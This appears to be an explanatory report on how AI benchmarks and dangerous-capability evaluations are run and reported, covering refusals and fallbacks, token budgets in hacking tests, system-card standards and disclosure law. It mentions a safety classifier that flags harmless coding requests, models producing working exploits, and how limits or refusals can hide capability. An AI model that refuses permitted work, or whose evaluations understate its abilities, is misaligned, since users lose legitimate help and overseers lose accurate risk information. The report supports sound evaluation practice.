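Safeguards that make a model refuse questions create a scoring problem that outside testers can't fully solve. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that some testers counted Claude Fable 5's refusals as failures. This penalises the model for questions it might have answered. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions is closer to what a customer would get with the fallback turned on, but it gives Fable 5 credit for another model's work.

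Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 2.1 depends on which Anthropic model is compared. In Anthropic's own figures, listed by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, scored 84.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Anthropic's lead is therefore 4.6 points with Mythos 5, which had restricted access, and 0.9 points with Fable 5, which anybody could buy.

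Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on this benchmark triggered a refusal from its safeguards and switched to Opus 4.8. If the other trials were unaffected, the average loss of 3.7 points came entirely from the trials that switched, where the success rate fell by about 18 points (3.7 / 0.209).

A lab can also change its safeguards after the tests. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier, a program that screens requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests. Results on professional services barely changed.

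The same change may have affected the Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 64.9 for Fable 5 in June. By September 1, Artificial Analysis listed it at 62, even though the August update had raised scores slightly overall. Launch-day results can describe a version of the model that customers no longer get, so testers need to repeat their runs when safeguards change.

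For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's default fallback to other models and reported that those models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure helps a reader judge how much the score depends on them, although a small share of tokens could still determine the outcome of a larger share of tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic could independently test Mythos 5, because the company didn't release it publicly. For three of the 14 benchmarks in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table, the Fable column contains only scores for Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.

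### Who can afford to test, and who pays

In June, The Decoder put the cost of one full run of the Intelligence Index at $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. A tester that covers every effort level of every new model has to pay for many such runs. Other tests are also expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. A run of PaperBench, where a model reproduces published research, costs about $9,500, including grading.

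Running HAL's $40,000 comparison eight times to measure reliability better would cost about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

Testers can cut costs by using fewer tasks, but this saves much less on agent benchmarks than on older question-and-answer benchmarks. On the older benchmarks, researchers reduced the computing power by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. On agent benchmarks, the best general method Hugging Face describes, which keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, achieves a reduction by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Hugging Face warns that unless somebody subsidises outside testers, only the labs that build the models could be able to test them reliably.

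Funding from labs also creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, and Google DeepMind funded the work on the linking method. In November, Artificial Analysis announced a benchmark it had launched with Google DeepMind, whose models it also ranks. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before release, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes Artificial Analysis scores. The Fable 5.1 report discloses the early access but not who paid for the tests.

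Labs also have some power over testers who need early access, since a lab can withhold its next model from a tester whose results it dislikes. So far, Artificial Analysis' reports don't suggest that the company fears this. The headline of its Fable 5.1 report included the 20% rise in cost per task, and its first report on Astra found almost no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, though it found significant gains in coding. These reports are good evidence against crude favouritism, but they can't rule out subtler influence, such as on the choice of tests for the index.

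The tester also depends on the labs' models for grading. In version 5 of the index, OpenAI models are the only AI graders for tests that make up 45% of the weight. For about half of that weight, the grader mainly checks an answer against a known solution, which leaves little room for bias. FrontierCode, worth 15%, leaves more room for bias because the grader also judges the quality of the code. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to reduce favouritism towards a model's own family. Using graders from several labs for FrontierCode too would make its results easier to trust when an OpenAI model comes first.

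## Reporting tests of dangerous capabilities

To decide whether a model is safe to release, a lab needs to know the most the model could do for an attacker with ample money, good tools and no safeguards in the way. A company choosing a model, by contrast, wants to know how well it works at a price the company would pay. Labs test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and publish the results in system cards. A high score on a well-designed test shows that the model has the capability, but a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the test may have stopped too early, used a poor harness or run a version trained to refuse.

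Safety decisions often depend on whether a lab can rule a capability out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it tightened its internal security. By launch, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

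### How limits and refusals lower a score

OpenAI found that ExploitGym's six-hour limit hardly affected Astra, but in another test the same limit would have led OpenAI to record a failure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

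Sol scored 5.5% on the recent version of ExploitBench with a 300-turn limit, and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The test has 20 software flaws, and the percentages fit ten attempts at each, or 11 and 23 successes out of 200. Astra's 39% is about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one, so the 300-turn limit made Sol look less dangerous than it was and exaggerated the jump to Astra. OpenAI points out in its launch post that customers don't face this limit, but doesn't say whether the limit also lowered Astra's score.

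The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured how much larger budgets help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed ten models' results on 71 hacking exercises. Each model made five attempts per exercise, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers calculated how fast each score was still rising at the limit:

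rate at the limit = (*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here *y*(*b*) is the percentage of attempts that succeed within *b* tokens, and the result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. All ten models were above 1 point, the researchers' threshold for still improving. This threshold is low, because two extra successes among the 355 attempts in the second half of the budget would be enough to pass it. The result shows that these models hadn't reached their ceilings at 50 million tokens, but not how far above the measured scores those ceilings are.

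Larger budgets help much less on some other benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on a sample of only 12 FrontierMath problems. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, added 0.3 points.

A model that runs out of tokens might not have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit in about 81% of its failed tasks on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget barely raised its score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped improving on Cybench within about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. A tester who stopped every model at 50 calls would have underestimated a cheap model that anyone can download. Extra spending barely raised scores on the paper's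 defensive benchmark, so a lab can't use defensive results to set the budget for an attack test.

Refusals can also hide a capability. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. If the threshold had been 55%, Astra would have wrongly appeared to be below it without the adjustment.

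For some of the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which doesn't refuse requests. This version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which is the right choice when the aim is to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

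### What ExploitBench's 100% and 39% show

Astra scored 61 points lower on the recent version of ExploitBench than on the original, which uses 41 older flaws. Descriptions of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data, but this might not explain the whole difference, because the two versions differ in other ways too.

The first difference is the scoring. On the original, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts produces a complete attack, and some credit for partial progress. The newer score, 39%, is the rate of complete attacks. It must be an average over several attempts, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number.

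If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). Counting the best of five attempts would then explain 53 of the 61 points by itself. It would explain none of the gap if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and always failed on the others. The actual contribution is probably somewhere in between.

The newer test may also be harder. It includes official releases of the Chrome browser, while the original covers only Chrome's JavaScript engine. If, for example, five of the 20 recent flaws can't be fully exploited under the test's rules, Astra's success rate on the other 15 would be 52%.

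Exposure to old flaws did play some part. OpenAI says it may have inflated the 100% score. In OpenAI's example, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one. This shows that memory helped on one task, but not how many points it added overall. To measure that, OpenAI would have to score both sets by the same rule, on similar targets, and remove any flaws that can't be fully exploited.

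The 39% score is more useful for a safety decision than the 100% score, because Astra can't have memorised flaws that became public after its training data ended. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. With only 20 flaws in the test, the standard error could be as high as 11 points, but even a score of 20% would show that Astra can attack new targets. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark at the lowest effort level OpenAI tested, so that benchmark can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

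### Three system cards against a reporting standard

Readers can judge a low score only if the lab describes the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for these descriptions, based on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria in six groups:

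| Group | Examples of what a lab should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, answer format, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, token and time limits |
| Model performance | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
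| Baseline | Scores of human experts, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, evidence that would have changed it, time allowed for review before release |

Each criterion in the standard has a minimum for partial credit and a longer list of requirements for full credit. For example, a lab gets full credit on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, only if it reports the maximum tokens or time and describes its methods in detail. The standard covers only the reporting, so a lab can meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

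*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. For most benchmarks, two researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled disagreements and asked the companies for corrections.

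Of the 23 criteria, at least one card fully met eight for some benchmark, and at least one partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven. Reporting on individual benchmarks met fewer criteria than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

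The labs left out different things. All three reported some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in virus research. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues show with three examples how such omissions affect a reader's conclusion:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. When the researchers added published scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini.
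- OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which asks for every correct answer, the test's developer later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI's result had hidden the improvement.
- Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without a sample question. Readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

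Important criteria that no card met included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the lab's conclusion. The missing elicitation details are the most serious gap, because without them a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

The study covers only three cards and one type of test, and its authors helped write the standard. They accept that other people could score some criteria differently. Still, it is easy to check whether a card includes a sample question, and the study's main finding doesn't depend on the criteria that are hard to score.

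### Later evidence

Some later system cards give more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) lists human baselines, thresholds and tests of helpful-only models among the details in an Anthropic system card. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the number of questions in TroubleshootingBench, how experts wrote and reviewed them, the human baseline, the threshold and the effect of refusals.

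In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. How openly a company describes its elicitation is one of six factors in this grade, and the expert reviewers could weight them as they liked, so the grades can't show whether reporting on elicitation has improved since the 2025 study. They do suggest that a study of only the three leading labs gives too favorable a picture of the industry.

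*Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good test. For example, a lab could meet the reporting criterion by disclosing that it limited a test to 20 turns, yet still learn almost nothing about what its model can do.

### Should system cards show score against budget?

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting dangerous capabilities as a curve over a range of budgets, which shows what both a well-funded group and someone with little money could do. A single score at a fixed budget shows at most one of these, and it doesn't show whether the model was still improving when the test ended.

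The most obvious objection is the cost of long runs, which a lab has to pay anyway if it wants to find the ceiling. Five attempts at each of 71 exercises, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens for one model. The rest of the curve adds almost no cost, because the lab only has to record how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded. OpenAI already does much of this. It plots Astra's ExploitGym results against output tokens, and it caps tokens but not time.

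More seriously, a flat curve can be falsely reassuring. It may flatten because the harness handles long tasks badly, and a better harness might raise the whole curve. Astra's results show how much the rest of the setup may matter. When OpenAI's own experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, it broke into a well-protected browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets also differed, so the setup may not fully explain the gap in results, but a curve from one setup can't show how well a model would do in another.

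The unit on the horizontal axis also matters. Dollars are the better measure for judging who could afford an attack, because they reflect differences in token prices. Irregular estimated that a successful attack cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol if both had the same token prices, but only about 17% less at Astra's higher launch prices.

Curves should be standard for tests in which a model works through a long task, especially when a lab uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. They matter less for short question-and-answer tests. HealthBench scores, for example, rose by only 0.3 points when the limit went from 16,000 to 10 million tokens. For such tests, one score is enough if the lab states the token limit and has checked that raising it doesn't help. When a lab publishes a curve, it should also report at least one alternative setup, as McCaslin and colleagues ask.

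### What labs have reason to withhold

Some details of these tests could help an attacker, and others could spoil the test for future models. Labs can usually publish something in their place:

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What a lab can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about weapons | They may contain dangerous knowledge or end up in training data | One sample with the sensitive parts removed |
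| Methods for getting around safeguards | Attackers could copy them | The general types of method and the hours spent |
| Names of the systems attacked | Their makers may not have fixed the flaws yet | The kind of system, the result and the time taken |
| Full prompts and harness | They may help attackers or competitors | A general description of the tools and setup |

OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system for the third reason. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private, but has shared them with selected outside experts.

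McCaslin and colleagues propose that labs give details they can't publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The third party would check the details and put a statement in the system card, and the lab would then not lose credit for leaving them out. Reed and colleagues recommend the same for elicitation, with the third party confirming that the lab followed good practice.

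This is a reasonable compromise, but readers would have to trust the third party instead of checking for themselves. The statement should list the material the third party saw and describe any disagreement it had with the lab. The third party's ties to the lab also matter, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance links to outside evaluators. Security concerns don't justify leaving out the token limit, the number of attempts or whether safeguards were on. These details would give an attacker very little help, and readers can't interpret a low score without them.

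## How to write a benchmark report that others can check

Readers need many of the same details to check an ordinary benchmark score as to check a safety test, but public records rarely include them. *Evaluation Cards* checked 50,461 public results for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the token limit, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one. On benchmarks where a model works through a long task, no result recorded the test's plan or its limits.

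The gap was widest for labs' own results. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none. Some labs may have given these settings in the text of a system card, where a database can miss them, but a reader comparing many models can't search a 200-page document for each score.

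### The steps

A lab can follow these steps in order, and a reviewer can use them to find what a report lacks:

1. Fix the list of benchmarks before testing the final model, and date the list.
2. Keep every benchmark from the last launch, or say why you dropped it.
3. Name the exact version of the model and of the tasks, and list any tasks you removed or corrected.
4. Run every effort level that customers can buy. For each one, give the score, the tokens of each type, the prices and the date.
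5. State the harness, the tools, the token and time limits, and how you scored refusals and fallback answers.
6. Give the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the standard error.
7. Mark who ran each rival's score, with which harness and at which effort level.
8. Log every later correction with its date, the old figure and the reason.

The first step, which researchers call preregistration, keeps a lab from picking its benchmarks after it has seen the scores. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistration, but the field is empty for every benchmark in the database. A lab that wants to keep an unreleased model secret could leave the dated list with an outside tester and publish it at launch. The lab could still add a benchmark later, as long as it labels the addition.

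The second step often takes only a sentence. For example, OpenAI could have explained why GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, was missing from the tables for GPT-6 Astra.

Task versions matter because many tasks are faulty. Wang and colleagues' auditing agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the models' ranking. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 have proposed changing 22 tasks in a single update, so scores from before and after such an update may not be comparable.

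The date of each test run matters because a model's performance can change after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about 100 short everyday tests on each model daily in the second half of August 2026. The scores varied enough that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 often traded the top three places. With so few tests, much of this variation could be chance, but readers can't look for a real change if the scores are undated.

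Artificial Analysis already publishes much of this for its Intelligence Index. For each test, its methodology page lists the number of tasks and repeats, the scoring rule, the weight, and whether the test is private. The page also includes descriptions of 14 retired tests and a version history, so readers can find out what an old score measured.

### One result written three ways

Astra's score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example because ARC Prize published more about it than OpenAI's launch table did. As a bare table entry, with two of the models OpenAI compared it with, the result looks like this:

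| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |

The scores are exact and easy to compare, but a reader can't tell from this row that Astra and Sol ran with different harnesses.

A plot of ARC Prize's results against cost, with a horizontal axis from $0 to $50,000 per run, would show two curves for Astra, one for each harness, with six points each. The Provider Adapter points would cluster near the top, all above 96%, at costs between $17,332 and $23,457. The Standard points would be lower and further right. The Standard run scored 35.2% for $49,791 with no reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at max effort. On both curves, cost would mostly fall as effort rises.

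Only two of the 12 points would be on the Pareto frontier, both from runs with the adapter. One scored 98.6% for $17,332 at max effort, and the other scored 99.9% for $18,817 at high effort. The plot makes it obvious that the harness mattered more than the effort level. It also shows that the last 1.3 percentage points cost $1,485. But that gain could be luck, because ARC Prize ran each setting only once, which the plot doesn't show.

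A full record has room for both the exact score and the curve. In this one, "missing" means that OpenAI left the detail out of its launch table and footnotes, and ARC Prize's figures fill some of the other gaps:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Score | 99.9% | OpenAI |
| Harness | Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction | OpenAI's footnote, ARC Prize |
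| Tester | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |
| Task set | Semi-private games | ARC Prize |
| Number of games | Missing | – |
| Effort level | High | ARC Prize |
| Attempts | One run | ARC Prize |
| Standard error | Missing | – |
| Cost of the run | $18,817 | ARC Prize |
| Tokens of each type | Missing | – |
| List prices per million tokens | $10 input, $1 cached input, $50 output | OpenAI |
| Other effort levels, same harness | 96.7% to 98.6%, for $17,332 to $23,457 | ARC Prize |
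| All effort levels, Standard harness | 17.5% to 62.7%, for $26,098 to $49,791 | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% with the Standard harness; cost missing | OpenAI, ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% at high effort; cost missing | OpenAI, ARC Prize |
| Changes | 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists; no changelog | TNW |

A complete version would list all 12 runs separately, but even this short one would prevent a likely mistake. The $26,000 that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite for testing Astra matches the cost of the Standard run at max effort, which scored 62.7%. A reader who saw that figure without the harness could easily mistake it for the cost of the 99.9% score, which was about $7,000 less.

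### What companies disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of the index, scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. Its 100 indicators cover training data, the models themselves and their use. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was 41. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because only nine indicators stayed the same and some became stricter.

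Nearly every company publishes benchmark results, but few publish what others would need to repeat the tests:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
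| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 (IBM) |
| Computing power and time for a stated task on stated hardware | 2 (IBM and Writer) |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each met only one of the four indicators on capabilities, the one for publishing any results. The index assessed models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it can't show whether the cost plots of 2026 improved reporting. It also has no indicator for cost per task. The closest one, in the last row of the table, covers computing power and time instead of price.

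A lab could follow all eight steps and still fail the indicator on code and prompts. The steps let a reader judge whether a comparison is fair and recalculate its cost. An outsider who wants to repeat the test exactly also needs the code, the prompts and access to the tasks, which a lab may have good reason to keep private.

Labs can use an existing format for these records. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared file format and a public database that held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each file covers one run and records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with any measure of uncertainty. A second file can hold every answer the model gave. The format also shows whether a result came from the developer, an independent tester or the person submitting the record.

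Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record. They have to file a correction or a retraction, which leaves the history visible. The database also keeps conflicting results. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because two testers used different harnesses.

Checking individual answers can reveal errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford test suite, and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer. On one benchmark, the two runs contained different questions because a software change had reordered the data. On another, one model's official answers were blank and had all scored zero.

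The format works only if people fill it in. On average across 31 sources of results, 23% of records include the token limit and 27% name the service that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that cost is still underreported and hard to work out, and that future versions of the format should make it easier to derive. For now, a lab that uses the format should add its token counts and prices as extra details.

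Other reporting formats differ in scope. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests. *Evaluation Cards* combines the records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags missing fields and conflicting scores. It found that 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had scores from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these conflicts are probably due to chance.

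### What the law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation of the model, including "the results of its evaluation". This wording seems broad enough to cover ordinary benchmarks, such as coding and mathematics tests. The developer must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but doesn't have to publish the results. For models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, an annex in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results.

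Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, covers basic documentation for all general-purpose models. The safety chapter, in the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), covers the detailed description of evaluations but applies only to models with systemic risk.

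In the safety chapter, evaluations are a way to assess those risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities, with resources that match a likely attacker's. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice key takeaways*, they must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release. The code requires a dated changelog for a company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks, but not for launch tables.

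California requires developers to publish a report, but with different information. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their reports must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

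| Rule | Ordinary benchmarks | Risk evaluations | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Probably covered | Covered | Authorities, on request |
| EU code, safety chapter | Only as evidence about a systemic risk | Covered | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Summaries only | The public |

None of these rules requires a lab to publish the harness, error or cost for an ordinary score. Even for risk evaluations, SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer could comply without giving the number of attempts or the token limit.

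### Objections to full disclosure

A lab has little reason to keep token counts secret once a model is on sale. The counts show competitors how long the model reasons, and perhaps what it costs to run, but customers can already see them because providers bill by the token. Artificial Analysis also publishes totals for whole test runs. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues record cost, time and token use with a benchmark that costs less than $50 to run.

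The argument is stronger for unreleased models and for effort levels that customers can't buy. In those cases, a lab could publish the cost per task and withhold the token counts. Readers could still draw a plot, but they couldn't recalculate it when prices change. SB 53 has a sensible rule for such gaps. A developer that removes a trade secret from its report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

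Testing every effort level can be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra cost about $358,500 in total. On the Intelligence Index, running all five of Astra's effort levels took 2.6 times as many output tokens as running max alone. OpenAI can afford to run every level, but many outside testers can't. They could run only the lowest, default and highest levels, which would have taken about 1.5 times as many tokens as max alone. Three levels can miss a peak between them, as they would have on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra did best at high effort. A tester should therefore choose the levels in advance and mark the others as not run.

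Small developers have less money for tests and fewer people to write reports. But most of the record takes little extra work once a test has run, because the testing software already logs the settings. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three common testing tools into their format. A record can be useful with only a few fields filled in, so a small developer could start with the model version, task version, harness, number of attempts and score. Small developers may also have fewer legal duties, because SB 53 requires risk summaries only from large companies and the EU code may exempt smaller ones from some reporting.

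Company size doesn't explain why the large labs don't disclose more. AI21 Labs, which is far smaller than Google, publishes code and prompts for its capability tests, and Google doesn't. Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to submit a transparency report. One that declined said its team was too busy. Another said such transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

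The hardest objection to answer is that labs will train for a fixed list of benchmarks. Choosing the list after training ends removes part of the risk, but a lab can still predict the rows kept from the last launch. Withholding some details of the results wouldn't help, because the lab would still know which benchmarks to train for. Publishing the overlap between training data and test questions would expose some of the problem, but none of the 13 companies in the index does this. New or private tasks offer better protection. A lab could keep the old rows to show progress and let an outside tester add several benchmarks that the lab learns about only after training.
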